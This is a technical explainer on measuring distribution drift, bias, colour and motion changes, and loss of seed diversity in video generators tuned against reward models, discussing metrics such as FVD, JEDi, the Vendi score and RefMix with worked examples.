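Average stability rose from 0.89 to between 0.93 and 0.96 for ethnicity, and from 0.98 to 0.99 or more for gender. *From Preferences to Prejudice* takes this to mean that tuning makes biased portrayals more persistent. But stability would also rise if tuning reduced motion or made faces larger or clearer, because the VLMs would then have fewer ambiguous frames to label. Measuring face size and movement would help separate these explanations.

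### Does the judge's preference predict the drift?

The researchers' audit of the reward models used images of men and women and prompts that did not specify gender. On average, HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations above women, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women higher by 0.10 and 0.12 standard deviations. Each tuned generator shifted towards the gender that its reward model scored higher.

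The sizes of the shifts do not match the sizes of the preferences. The base model produced about 9.2 men for every woman. Tuning with HPSv2.0 multiplied these odds by about 2.4, whereas tuning with HPSv2.1 divided them by nearly 6, although HPSv2.1's measured preference was only a sixth as large. Odds are more useful than percentage points here because a base share of 90% leaves little room to rise. Under the ideal tuning formula, the stronger preference would have changed the odds more if β and the scale of the scores were the same.

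One possible explanation is that HPSv2.1 rewards facial features that the generator tends to associate with women. This would fit Mannering and colleagues' noise-optimisation experiment, where nearly all changes in perceived gender under HPSv2.1 were from male to female. The audit predicted the direction of the drift but not its size, so an evaluator still has to count the generator's output.

A follow-up experiment gives stronger evidence that the reward causes the shift. The researchers trained two reward models on 2.94 million pairs of images, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same thing. One reward model learned to prefer the man and the other the woman, and both also saw image pairs without faces. Tuning the same generator against them produced 98% men in one case and 65% in the other. The preferred gender was the main planned difference between the reward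 models, so it probably caused the gap.

### Choosing the right base model

*From Preferences to Prejudice* also compares two publicly released tuned generators with their base models. T2V-Turbo, tuned from VideoCrafter-2 with HPSv2.1 and two video–text models, had a gender score of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for VideoCrafter-2. This is a shift towards men, whereas tuning with HPSv2.1 alone moved the score in the opposite direction.

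The additional reward models may explain some of the difference, but T2V-Turbo was also distilled. The distilled version of VideoCrafter-2 already scored 0.80 before any tuning against a reward, so more than half of the apparent shift could come from distillation. To isolate the effect of the reward, evaluators need a base model given the same additional training without the reward.

The other generator, InstructVideo, is a version of the ModelScope model tuned with HPSv2.0. Seven ethnic groups and two generators give 14 tests for a change in the gender score, and five have p-values below 0.05. The paper describes no correction for multiple tests. Three of the five results remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, and four do after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Correction matters less in the main experiment, where most of the p-values are below 0.001.

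### A changing reference point

The ethnicity results are harder to interpret. The paper defines a group's representation score as its share of the clips minus 1/7, the share it would have if all seven groups appeared equally often. This score cannot fall below about −0.14, yet the published tables contain values as low as −0.43. Each model's scores add up to zero across only the groups that appeared in its clips, so the calculation seems to have used the number of those groups instead of seven.

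If so, the reference point changed whenever a group disappeared from the output. For the neutral prompts, the published score for White people fell from 0.64 to 0.43 after tuning with HPSv2.1, which the paper describes as an improvement in balance. But the base model produced four groups and the tuned model only two, so the share of White people would have risen from 89% (0.64 + 1/4) to 93% (0.43 + 1/2). With HPSv2.0, the share would have fallen only from 89% to 87%, although the score dropped from 0.64 to 0.37.

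Simpson's diversity index avoids this problem. It is the chance that two randomly chosen clips show people from different groups, calculated as 1 − ΣP², where each P is one group's share. The base model's average was about 0.15, and none of the three tuned models differed significantly from it. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of a gender shift but much weaker evidence of a change in overall ethnic diversity. Publishing the raw counts alongside any index would let readers notice such problems.

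### Drift that researchers noticed in images

Most descriptions of drift in subject and style come from researchers looking at pictures. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, for example, shows unrequested people and a move towards anime in images from step 780 of a GRPO run on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The researchers attribute the added figures to their reward model, which tended to score images containing people higher. Early in training, the reward and a separate PickScore measurement rose together, but later PickScore stopped rising or fell. Penalties for moving away from the base model delayed the problem.

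The paired count of people described above would show how common such insertions were. Repeating it at several checkpoints would show whether the insertions began before PickScore stopped rising.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares how different rewards changed one image generator, Janus-Pro-1B. One run used HPS, and another used Grounding DINO, a detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. A third used a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt, and a fourth combined HPS with the detector. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but the results for HPS alone stop at 1,200 because its metrics collapsed soon afterwards.

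The HPS-trained model produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and adding the detector did not remove this effect. Training against the detector or the VLM judge instead produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Hong and colleagues identified these tendencies by inspection and did not measure saturation or count background objects, though both would be easy to do. The result for the VLM judge suggests that evaluators should look for missing scenery as well as added subjects.

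All four runs also produced structural errors, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues tested whether existing rewards penalised such errors, using 202 pairs of one clean and one flawed image. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, close to chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A detector can therefore count a bent racket as a racket and miss the distortion, so object counts give only limited information about a tuned model.

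Hong and colleagues used about 200 example images to refine the instructions for a general-purpose VLM so that it could detect these errors. The VLM then scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding its score to the HPS reward raised realism on the WISE image benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. HPS training alone had already raised realism from the base model's 0.36, even though the researchers saw unnatural colours, so a general realism score can rise while a particular style drift develops.

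### Measuring colour and contrast

Simple formulas can turn an impression such as "oversaturated" into a number for each frame. Evaluators average that number over the clip and compare the two models on the same prompts. In the formulas below, R, G and B are a pixel's red, green and blue values from 0 to 255.

**Mean saturation** is the average over all pixels of

S = (max(R, G, B) − min(R, G, B)) / max(R, G, B),

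with S = 0 for black. A grey pixel scores 0 and a pure colour scores 1. The measure can mislead in dark scenes because a nearly black pixel with values (20, 0, 0) also scores 1.

**The Hasler and Süsstrunk colourfulness index** takes account of how varied the colours are. It uses two colour differences for each pixel, rg = R − G and yb = (R + G)/2 − B. With σ for the standard deviation over the frame and μ for the mean, the index is

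M = √(σ_rg² + σ_yb²) + 0.3·√(μ_rg² + μ_yb²).

A frame filled with orange (255, 165, 0) has an index of about 69. If half the frame changes to blue (0, 90, 255), the index rises to about 228, although mean saturation stays at 1. The index can therefore distinguish a uniform warm tint from a grade that contrasts orange with blue.

**Luminance contrast** measures how widely light and dark areas differ. Evaluators convert the pixel values to linear light, calculate the luminance Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B, and take its standard deviation over the frame. Dividing by the mean luminance makes the measure insensitive to uniform brightening. Contrast is best calculated frame by frame, because pooling a whole clip's pixels would make a slow fade to black look like high contrast.

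**Colour temperature** describes where a colour lies between warm orange and cool blue, in kelvins. Evaluators convert the frame's average colour to the standard chromaticity coordinates x and y. McCamy's approximation then gives

T = 449n³ + 3525n² + 6823.3n + 5520.33, where n = (x − 0.3320)/(0.1858 − y).

Standard daylight has a colour temperature of about 6,500 K and a traditional light bulb about 2,850 K, so a shift towards golden-hour light would lower the figure. The formula works only for colours fairly close to white. It also cannot separate the colour of the light from the colour of the objects, so a wheat field at noon may register as warm.

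These measures need a paired test on the differences. If colourfulness rises by an average of 6 points over 200 prompts and the differences have a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is 30/√200, or about 2.1. The rise is then 2.8 standard errors from zero and unlikely to be chance. It could still come from changed content, such as more flower gardens, instead of changed colour grading. Both models' clips also need the same file format and colour settings, since a mismatch in how software reads the range from black to white can alter contrast and saturation throughout.

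### Estimating framing, focus and camera movement

Shot size describes how much of the subject is in view. For people, it can be classified by which joints a pose detector finds in the frame. A frame that shows only the head and shoulders is a close-up, one that reaches the hips is a medium shot, and one that includes the ankles is a full shot. If the whole body takes up only a small part of the frame's height, the shot is wide. Scenes without people need another measure, such as the size of the main object or a VLM's label, and these give less consistent categories.

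Depth of field is the range of distances that appear in focus. It is often shallow in cinematic images, with a sharp subject against a blurred background. Evaluators estimate it by separating the subject from the background with a segmentation model and comparing the sharpness of edges in the two regions. Comparing edges is more reliable than comparing fine detail across each whole region, because a clear sky has little detail even when it is in focus. Motion blur can look like shallow focus, so frames with fast movement need separate treatment.

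Camera movement requires at least two frames. An optical-flow model estimates how far each point moves from one frame to the next. After masking out people and vehicles that move by themselves, evaluators fit a single movement to the remaining background:

u = a + s·x − θ·y,  v = b + θ·x + s·y.

Here x and y give a point's position relative to the centre of the frame, and u and v are its horizontal and vertical displacements. The values a and b measure sideways and vertical movement, s measures enlargement and θ measures rotation. An s of 0.01 per frame, for example, enlarges the picture by about 27% over 24 frames, as in a slow push towards the subject.

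This model cannot separate forward camera movement from zooming in, since both enlarge the picture. Moving the camera shifts nearby objects more than distant ones, so a three-dimensional reconstruction can separate the two in real footage. Generated clips sometimes have inconsistent geometry, which makes the reconstruction fail. If it fails more often for one video model than for the other, leaving out the failed clips biases the comparison.

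There is little published evidence for these measures in tuned video. *From Preferences to Prejudice* covers gender and ethnicity but reports no colour, framing or camera statistics. The two studies of image generators describe colour and style only in words. Research on describing sets of images does report a measured change in saturation, but between two releases of an image generator, not before and after tuning a model against a judge.

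### Finding differences that nobody listed

A checklist covers only the differences its designers thought to include. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, which searches for differences without a checklist. A captioning model describes 20 random images from each set, and a language model uses the captions to propose differences, such as "more people posing for a picture". VisDiff repeats this with several samples to collect more candidates.

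The second stage tests each proposal on all the images, because a pattern found in 20 images can easily fail to hold for the full set. CLIP measures how well each image matches the description. VisDiff then calculates the chance that a random image from one set matches the description better than a random image from the other, where 50% means no difference. It discards proposals that fail a significance test and ranks the rest.

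Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare images generated by Stable Diffusion versions 1 and 2 from the same prompts. According to VisDiff, version 2 produced more vibrant, contrasting colours and more images with frames or borders. They confirmed the colour difference by measuring saturation. On the 1,634 prompts used to find the differences, average saturation was 112.6 for version 2 and 110.5 for version 1. On 10,000 new prompts, the averages were 98.0 and 93.5.

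Nobody had previously reported the white borders, and a checklist of people, colours and camera angles would not have covered them. Optimisation could plausibly favour them, since Hwang and colleagues found that adding black borders to an image raised GPT-4.1's scores.

VisDiff can miss real differences. On the hardest pairs in its benchmark, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains, its top proposal scored 61%, with half credit for partial matches, and the best of its top five scored 80%. These sets were completely distinct, whereas tuning usually changes only how often something appears. In a test where Dunlap and colleagues mixed the sets so that an attribute appeared in 70% of one and 30% of the other, the top proposal's accuracy fell from 63% to 49%. The rise from 30% to 46% in the earlier example is a much smaller difference and would probably be harder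 to find.

Later work on images addresses some of these limits. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) gives the language model structured descriptions of each whole set instead of separate captions, and it outperformed VisDiff in five of six comparisons. *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* (2025) introduces CompCon, which searches for visual differences that appear only with certain prompts. This suits cases where tuning adds warm colours only to happy scenes, because an average over all prompts could hide the shift.

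These methods work on still images. Evaluators could apply them to video frames, which would reveal new objects or colours but not a change in camera movement. To detect camera movement, the first stage would need captions that describe motion reliably. CLIP is also a questionable choice for the second stage when the training judge is HPS or PickScore, because it may miss the same things they do.

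Evaluators looking for drift that isn't on their checklist should set some prompts aside for testing. They could search for differences in the clips from 100 prompts, then test each proposed difference on clips from another 100, correcting for the number of differences tested. Testing a difference on the clips where they found it would make chance patterns look real. Once a difference passes, evaluators can add it to the checklist and count it directly, as Dunlap and colleagues did when they used edge detection to measure the white borders.

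## How far has the whole output distribution moved from the base model's?

Counting needs a list of attributes, and VisDiff finds only differences that captions mention. Other measures compare the two models' entire sets of clips. A pretrained network turns each clip into a feature vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and a formula measures how far the tuned model's vectors are from the base model's. The result can reflect changes that nobody thought to list, but it doesn't show what they are, and it depends heavily on what the network encodes.

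### The Fréchet video distance

The most common of these measures, the Fréchet video distance (FVD), summarises each set of vectors by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ. For base clips b and tuned clips t, it is

FVD = ‖μ_b − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_b + Σ_t − 2(Σ_bΣ_t)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If both sets followed Gaussian distributions, this would be the smallest average squared distance over which one could move the points of one set to turn it into the other. Researchers usually compare generated clips with real ones. To measure drift, evaluators put the base model's clips in place of the real ones. The same formula applied to features of still images gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID).

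With a single feature, the FVD formula reduces to (μ_b − μ_t)² + (σ_b − σ_t)². A shift of 3 in the mean with no change in spread gives 9, and so does a fall in the standard deviation from 5 to 2 with no change in the mean. A new look and a loss of variety can therefore produce the same total. FVD also pools the videos from all prompts. If tuning removed golden light from videos for sunset prompts and added it to those for overcast ones, the pooled features might hardly change.

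The vectors come from I3D, a network trained to recognise 400 human actions in the Kinetics-400 dataset, and the usual version of FVD uses one number per action. Such a network can often recognise an action without using motion. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* that it can recognise "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone, because no other category contains one.

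### More weight on frames than on motion

Ge and colleagues tested this by damaging real videos. They applied the same warp or blur to every frame of a clip in one set, and a new warp or blur to each frame in the other, which made the clips flicker. FID differed by at most 1.1% between the sets, so single frames were about equally bad in both. Yet the flicker raised FVD by only 3.6% to 35.7% across six datasets.

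In a second experiment, the researchers generated 16,384 clips with each of several older video models, froze every clip on its first frame to remove motion, and chose 2,048 of them to make FVD as low as possible. This cut FVD by 32% to 55% compared with a random choice. For one model of time-lapse skies, the chosen frozen clips scored 115.6, better than the 157.1 of the same model's moving clips. The procedure resembles best-of-N selection with FVD as the judge, and it shows how far FVD can fall without any improvement in motion.

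Selecting among frozen clips lowered the distance less, by 5% to 13%, when it was computed with features from VideoMAE-v2, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled videos. Ge and colleagues attributed most of the difference to this training method, because networks trained on the same videos with action labels showed much more of the bias.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, confirmed the result by splitting the distance into parts. They used the optimal transport map from one Gaussian to the other and measured how much of the movement lies along each direction in feature space. The parts along perpendicular directions add up to the full distance. For blurred, flickering clips, the ten main directions linked to appearance accounted for 66% of the I3D distance, and the ten linked to flicker accounted for 27%. With VideoMAE-v2, the shares were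 18% and 61%. The two groups of directions overlap, so the same movement can be counted in both shares.

The same method can suggest what separates two sets. Lee and Kim compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with photographs from the COCO dataset and found that one direction accounted for 24% of the FID. This direction ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, and the generated images were closer to the simple end. The second direction mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting. Along it, the two sets had the same average, but the generated images had 0.56 times the variance of the photographs. Applying the method to base and tuned clips would distinguish a change in the average from a loss of variance. It could also measure the simpler scenes that Hong and colleagues noticed by eye.

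### JEDi and the number of clips

FVD also needs many clips because it estimates a covariance matrix, which contains 80,200 separate values for 400 features and nearly a million for VideoMAE-v2's 1,408. *Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero and colleagues, 2024) also reports that FVD's assumption of Gaussian features fails. Three standard tests rejected the assumption for features extracted from clips in each of 11 datasets.

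Their alternative, JEDi, takes features from V-JEPA, a network that learns to predict hidden parts of a video in abstract form, and compares them by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(b, b′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(b, t)].

Here b and b′ are two base clips, t and t′ are two tuned clips, and the kernel k measures how similar two vectors are. The result is zero if clips are as similar to the other model's clips as to those from their own model. JEDi uses a polynomial kernel, which adds a constant to the vectors' dot product and raises the sum to a power. MMD doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution or require estimating a full covariance matrix.

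Luo and colleagues counted how many clips each measure needed to stay within 5% of its value at 5,000 clips. On UCF-101, a dataset of human actions, FVD needed 4,350 and JEDi needed 700 (16% as many). On a dataset of hand movements, FVD needed 4,700 and JEDi needed 800. FVD may need even more, because both its figures are close to the 5,000-clip reference. The comparison also used training and test clips from the same dataset, which differ little. It shows how quickly each measure settles, not how small a drift it can detect. Their paper, *Beyond FVD*, also reports that JEDi agrees 34% better with human evaluation on average, but people were evaluating quality, not drift.

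JEDi has not replaced FVD. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), on generating videos of car crashes, reports both in one comparison, on only 200 generated clips. *ReactDrive* (2026), on simulated driving, uses FID and FVD. Papers also calculate FVD differently. *PhysStream* (2026) uses I3D's 400 outputs, whereas *Taming Video Models for 3D and 4D Generation via Zero-Shot Camera Control* (2025) uses 1,024 values from I3D's pooling layer. An FVD from one paper therefore can't serve as a benchmark for another.

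Some researchers also measure movement separately, using the Fréchet video motion distance (FVMD). *Forecasting Motion in the Wild* (2026) describes the calculation. Software tracks points through the clip, computes their velocities and accelerations, and sorts these by direction into histograms that give larger movements more weight. The Fréchet formula then compares the histograms. *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026) reports FVMD beside FVD because FVD is less sensitive to fine motion. FVMD is therefore useful alongside FVD when a generator's judge may favour still clips.

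FVMD still needs enough clips. *PhysStream* computes it by cutting 64 videos into 2,176 overlapping windows, but Luo and colleagues warn that overlapping windows bias a distance because they repeat the same material.

Even two sets of clips from the same model will differ, so all these measures need a noise floor. Evaluators can estimate it by generating a second set of base clips with new seeds and measuring its distance from the first. They can also swap the labels "base" and "tuned" at random within each prompt, recompute the distance, and repeat this a thousand times. If the original distance exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, chance probably doesn't explain it.

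### Training a classifier to tell the models apart

A fixed network may not encode the property that changed, so in the classifier two-sample test, evaluators train a new network on clips labelled by model and measure its accuracy on clips from prompts it hasn't seen. If the models produce the same distribution, no classifier can beat 50% except by luck. On 400 held-out clips, each from a different prompt and half from each model, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would be four standard errors above chance.

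The best possible accuracy for a classifier that tells tuned clips from base clips is (1 + D)/2, where D is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the two models' probabilities for any set of clips. In the golden-hour example, tuning raised the share of golden clips from 20% to 65%, so D is 0.45. The best classifier labels golden clips "tuned" and the rest "base", and it is right about 65% of the tuned clips and 80% of the base clips, or 72.5% overall. A real classifier may fall short of the best one, so low accuracy doesn't prove that the models match.

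The best classifier's log-odds that a clip came from the tuned model are log(p/p_ref). Under the ideal tuning formula, this equals r/β plus a constant for each prompt, so the classifier would effectively learn the training judge's score, r. If the classifier separates the models well but its log-odds bear little relation to that score, the generator has changed in ways that the judge's preferences alone don't explain.

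Evaluators can then find out what the classifier relies on by retraining it on black-and-white clips, single frames or clips with the background masked. If removing colour lowers accuracy from 72% to 55%, most of the detectable difference was in the colour. They can also run a search like VisDiff on the clips that the classifier rates most confidently, then count how often the proposed differences appear in clips generated from new prompts.

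The classifier can reach high accuracy for trivial reasons. If the two sets of files differ in compression or frame rate, it will learn that difference first. Tuning may also leave a faint texture that no viewer would notice but that could let the classifier reach 99% accuracy. Literature searches found no published use of this test on a video generator before and after tuning, so how often this happens is unknown.

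### Leaving the base model's range or covering less of it

Precision and recall measure the shift with two numbers instead of one. To calculate precision, evaluators draw a sphere around each base clip's feature vector, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the base clips. Precision is the share of tuned clips that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall is the share of base clips that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the tuned clips. Low precision means the tuned model makes clips unlike any in the base sample. High precision with low recall means it stays within the old range but covers less of it.

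Neither number changes much when the proportions of different clips change. If golden clips go from 20% to 65% and both golden and other clips remain common, nearly every clip still has close neighbours in the other set. A few odd clips can also have very large spheres, which inflate the result. Lee and Kim mention two later variants, density and coverage, that are more robust to such outliers.

The most complete before-and-after figures come from image models. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion against PickScore and, separately, against HPSv2. It used the base model's images as the reference. The table shows results for the models tuned against PickScore, using 100 prompts for version 1.5 and 200 for version 3.5 Medium. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different images a set contains.

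| | Recall | FID | Vendi score | Reward (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.5** | | | | |
| Base model | 1.00 | 0 | 94.1 | 0.30 |
| CADS, no training | 0.65 | 8.3 | 97.4 | 0.28 |
| GRPO | 0.22 | 23.7 | 43.7 | 0.70 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.34 | 18.1 | 55.0 | 0.67 |
| DRIFT | 0.34 | 22.1 | 56.5 | 0.94 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium** | | | | |
| Base model | 1.00 | 0 | 81.2 | 0.29 |
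| CADS, no training | 0.60 | 5.8 | 84.8 | 0.27 |
| GRPO | 0.08 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 0.80 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.12 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 0.81 |
| DRIFT | 0.18 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 0.94 |

GRPO more than halved the Vendi score of both generators, and recall fell to 0.22 and 0.08. The 0.22 is less certain, because the paper prints the same four-digit value for another method. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because GRPO's recall for that generator was 0.20 in the paper's separate test on 40 prompts.

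The base rows compare the base images with themselves, which guarantees a recall of 1 and an FID of 0. A fresh set of base images would have lower recall and a higher FID, so part of each change is sampling noise. CADS adds noise to the encoded prompt during generation without changing the weights. Its images were slightly more varied than the base model's, yet recall still dropped to 0.65 and 0.60. Low recall alone doesn't prove a loss of variety. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports no precision figures, so it is unclear how many tuned images fall outside the base model's range.

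*Beyond the Dirac Delta* proposes a method called DRIFT, an acronym unrelated to drift in the sense used here. Among other changes, the method adds a bonus for variety within each group of images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reached a much higher reward than GRPO with a KL penalty and a slightly higher Vendi score, but its FID was also higher. The paper notes that gains in reward and diversity do not always bring a model closer to the pretrained distribution. If tuning makes a model's output varied in a new way, both its diversity score and its distance from the base model can rise.

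### What the reference set decides

To measure drift directly, the reference set must be samples from the base model. Distance from real video measures closeness to recorded footage, and distance from a curated set measures closeness to the curators' taste. Suppose average saturation is 0.40 in the base clips, 0.50 in the tuned clips, 0.30 in ordinary footage and 0.55 in a set of admired films, with equal spreads. On saturation alone, the Fréchet distance between base and tuned clips is 0.01. Tuning looks like harm when the reference is ordinary footage, because the distance rises from 0.01 to 0.04, but like progress when the reference is the films, because the distance falls from 0.0225 to 0.0025.

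Lee and Kim found this pattern in images. They raised the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50, which moved the average features in a similar direction in all six comparisons. FID worsened against COCO and two other general image collections, improved against two sets of face photographs, and hardly changed against a set chosen for its aesthetics. Each comparison used captions from its own reference set, so the generated images differed between comparisons as well as the reference images.

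Distance from a reference distribution does not measure quality, whichever reference is used. In the earlier examples, the shift towards golden light and the improvement in hands are equally large changes in probability. The feature network may even be more sensitive to the change in light, because light affects the whole frame and hands take up only a small part of it.

### Why the logged KL divergence is a weak measure

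Training software often records the KL divergence from the base model, which looks like a free measurement of drift. For a diffusion model, the software computes it along the denoising path:

KL(p ‖ p_ref) = E over x from p of Σ_t KL(p(·|x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(·|x_t, c)).

At each step t, both networks receive the same noisy latent x_t, and the term depends on the squared difference between their predictions. The latents come from the tuned model's own samples, and the base model may be unreliable on them, so the logged figure has the same weakness as the KL penalty. Because both networks started from the same weights, their predictions may be similar even on inputs that neither was trained to handle. Ye and colleagues saw artefacts appear while the logged KL stayed stable, and they add that small differences at each step can accumulate into a large shift by the end.

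The measure also reacts weakly to lost variety, because it averages only over clips that the tuned model makes. If the tuned model stops producing a fifth of the base model's output and keeps the proportions of the rest, the divergence is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The golden-hour shift, which removes nothing, gives about 0.48. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* notes that once the model stops sampling a region during training, the penalty provides no signal to bring that region back.

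Reversing the direction of the divergence addresses this weakness. Ye and colleagues do this by averaging over a fixed dataset instead of the tuned model's samples. This forward divergence equals the ordinary denoising loss apart from a constant, and they use it as a penalty during training. Evaluators could also use this approach, by adding noise to the base model's clips and comparing how well the two models remove it. If the tuned model's error increases most over the base model's on clips of grey, overcast harbours, it has probably become less likely to produce them.

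## Do different seeds still give different videos?

Given a prompt for a harbour, a tuned generator can return almost the same clip for every seed, even though each clip is attractive and matches the prompt. Scores for single clips can't reveal this loss of variety. To measure a model's seed diversity, evaluators fix the prompt, change only the seed and calculate how much the resulting clips differ. Unlike recall, which requires a sample from the base model to evaluate the tuned one, seed diversity can be calculated for each model separately. The change from the base model's value to the tuned model's is a measure of drift.

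### The average distance between clips

For each prompt c, evaluators generate R clips from different seeds and use a pretrained encoder to turn each clip into a feature vector φ. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, calculate seed diversity as

D(c) = 1 − 2/(R(R − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} cos(φ_i, φ_j).

The sum runs over all pairs of clips, so eight clips give 28 pairs. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so D(c) is zero if all the clips are identical. The model's overall figure is the average of D(c) over the prompts. Tang and colleagues study distillation, but the same measurement works for optimisation against a judge.

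An image encoder produces a vector for every frame. Evaluators can average these into one vector per clip, or compare two clips frame by frame and average the distances. Averaging the vectors discards the order of the frames, so a clip of a door opening and the same clip played backwards would have a distance of zero.

Seed diversity has to be measured within each prompt, because variety across prompts is a separate property. Suppose the base model's clips have an average brightness of 0.7 for "a desert" and 0.3 for "a city street", and seeds vary by about 0.05 around each average. If both averages are 0.5 after tuning and the seeds still vary by 0.05, seed diversity in brightness has not changed, but the model has acquired a house style that makes deserts and streets look more alike. Conversely, a model that returns one fixed clip for each prompt has no seed diversity, but its clips from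 100 prompts could still look varied. Evaluators can check for a house style by taking one clip per prompt and averaging the distances between those clips.

### The Vendi score

The average distance does not show how many kinds of clip a model produces. *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts a measure from ecology, where researchers calculate diversity as the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. In place of species, it uses a matrix K that holds the similarity between every two of the n clips, with 1 on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λ of K/n are never negative and add up to one, so they can take the place of the species' shares:

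Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

Zero eigenvalues add nothing to the sum. The score is 1 if all the clips are identical and n if they are all completely different from one another. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of diversity measures, therefore interprets it as the effective number of unique items.

If the similarity between any two of four clips is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are different, each group of m identical clips gives one eigenvalue of m/4. Two pairs of identical clips give eigenvalues of ½ and ½, an entropy of ln 2 and a Vendi score of 2. Three identical clips and one different clip give eigenvalues of ¾ and ¼, an entropy of 0.562 and a score of about 1.75.

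The Vendi score and the average distance can rank two models differently. Suppose one model's 16 clips fall into two groups of eight identical clips, while another model produces 12 identical clips and four that differ from those and from each other. The average distance is higher for the first model (0.53 against 0.45), but the Vendi score is higher for the second (about 2.5 against 2) because it gives more weight to rare kinds of clip. Reporting both would show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of measure.

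With real encoders, the effective number is usually small. *RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) reports a Vendi score of 1.60 for sets of 16 images whose average cosine distance is 0.084. If every pair were that far apart, the formula would give 1.63. Visibly different pictures of the same subject can have very similar vectors, so a low score doesn't mean that a viewer would see only one or two different pictures. The highest possible score grows with the number of clips, so evaluators need the same number of clips from each model.

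### Why training on a model's own clips narrows its output

Many tuning methods are on-policy, meaning they train the generator on clips it has just made. The methods that Kim and colleagues study score a group of clips for each prompt, as GRPO does, then add noise to the clips and use the scores to adjust how the model denoises them. A kind of clip missing from the group therefore has no direct influence on the update.

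If a kind of clip has probability p, the chance that at least one appears in a group of N is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With groups of 24 videos, a kind of video that makes up 5% of the output appears in about 71% of groups. If its share falls to 1%, it appears in only 21%. It then appears less often in training, so its share can fall further. Larger groups help, but at a 1% share, a group needs about 300 videos for a 95% chance of including it.

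This can remove clips that the judge likes. Under the ideal tuning formula, two kinds of clip with the same score keep the same relative odds, but in finite groups the rarer kind is missing more often. Kim and colleagues showed this with a small model that generated points in nine clusters along a line. Only the two end clusters had a high reward. The base model covered all nine, but after 1,500 updates with a method called NFT, most samples fell in just one of the two rewarded clusters. A loss of variety is therefore weak evidence that the judge preferred the clips that remain.

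The proposed remedy, RefMix, keeps the reward unchanged. For part of each group, the base model performs the first, noisiest denoising steps, which largely determine the layout, and the current model finishes the clip. This brings back layouts that the current model has nearly stopped producing.

The early steps also matter in distilled image generators. In a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Tang and colleagues replaced only the first step with the corresponding steps of the slower original. Seed diversity rose from 0.214 to 0.312, above the original's 0.269. A similar swap between a base model and a tuned model could help identify the steps at which the tuned model loses variety.

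### A test on video, and why the rewards should match

Kim and colleagues also tuned a video generator, Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, using PickScore averaged over all 17 frames of each clip as the reward. They evaluated it on 48 held-out prompts, with eight videos per prompt. The table shows average distances measured with two image networks. DINOv3 was trained on images without captions. LPIPS compares images using a network's internal layers and is more sensitive to differences in local detail.

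| Model | PickScore | DINOv3 diversity | LPIPS diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.72 | 0.202 | 0.579 |
| NFT | 21.26 | 0.086 | 0.423 |
| NFT with RefMix | 21.47 | 0.086 | 0.499 |

Tuning with NFT reduced DINOv3 diversity by 57% and LPIPS diversity by 27%. In one example, the tuned model showed a speedboat from nearly the same angle for each seed. The paper also reports oversaturated backgrounds. The average score from VideoReward, which was not used in training, still rose from −3.20 to −0.90. Scores from a held-out judge can rise even as videos become less diverse across seeds, if the judge scores one clip at a time.

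RefMix does not increase DINOv3 diversity in the table, but the model with RefMix also has a higher reward. This makes a direct comparison misleading, because diversity fell as reward rose during training in the paper's image experiments. A run that stops early may look better at preserving diversity simply because it has changed the generator less.

To compare the two tuned models at the same reward, the researchers used the base model for between 0% and 25% of the denoising steps when generating the test videos. A larger share generally increased diversity and lowered the reward, which gave a curve of diversity against reward for each model. At the reward NFT reached with no base-model steps, the RefMix model had 20.3% more DINOv3 diversity, which implies a value of about 0.103, about half the base model's. The published results give no confidence interval for the 20.3%.

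Seed diversity depends on the sampling procedure as well as the weights. In the image experiments with PickScore, the RefMix model was less varied than the NFT model when neither used the base model during generation (0.085 against 0.093), although their rewards were almost equal. A comparison of seed diversity should therefore specify the number of steps, the guidance strength (how strongly the sampler pushes each clip towards the prompt) and any use of another model during generation, and keep them the same unless the difference is part of the test.

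Evaluators can make a similar comparison by saving several checkpoints from each training run and plotting diversity against reward. Models with equal reward can still differ in quality, though, because reward hacking may account for more of one model's score.

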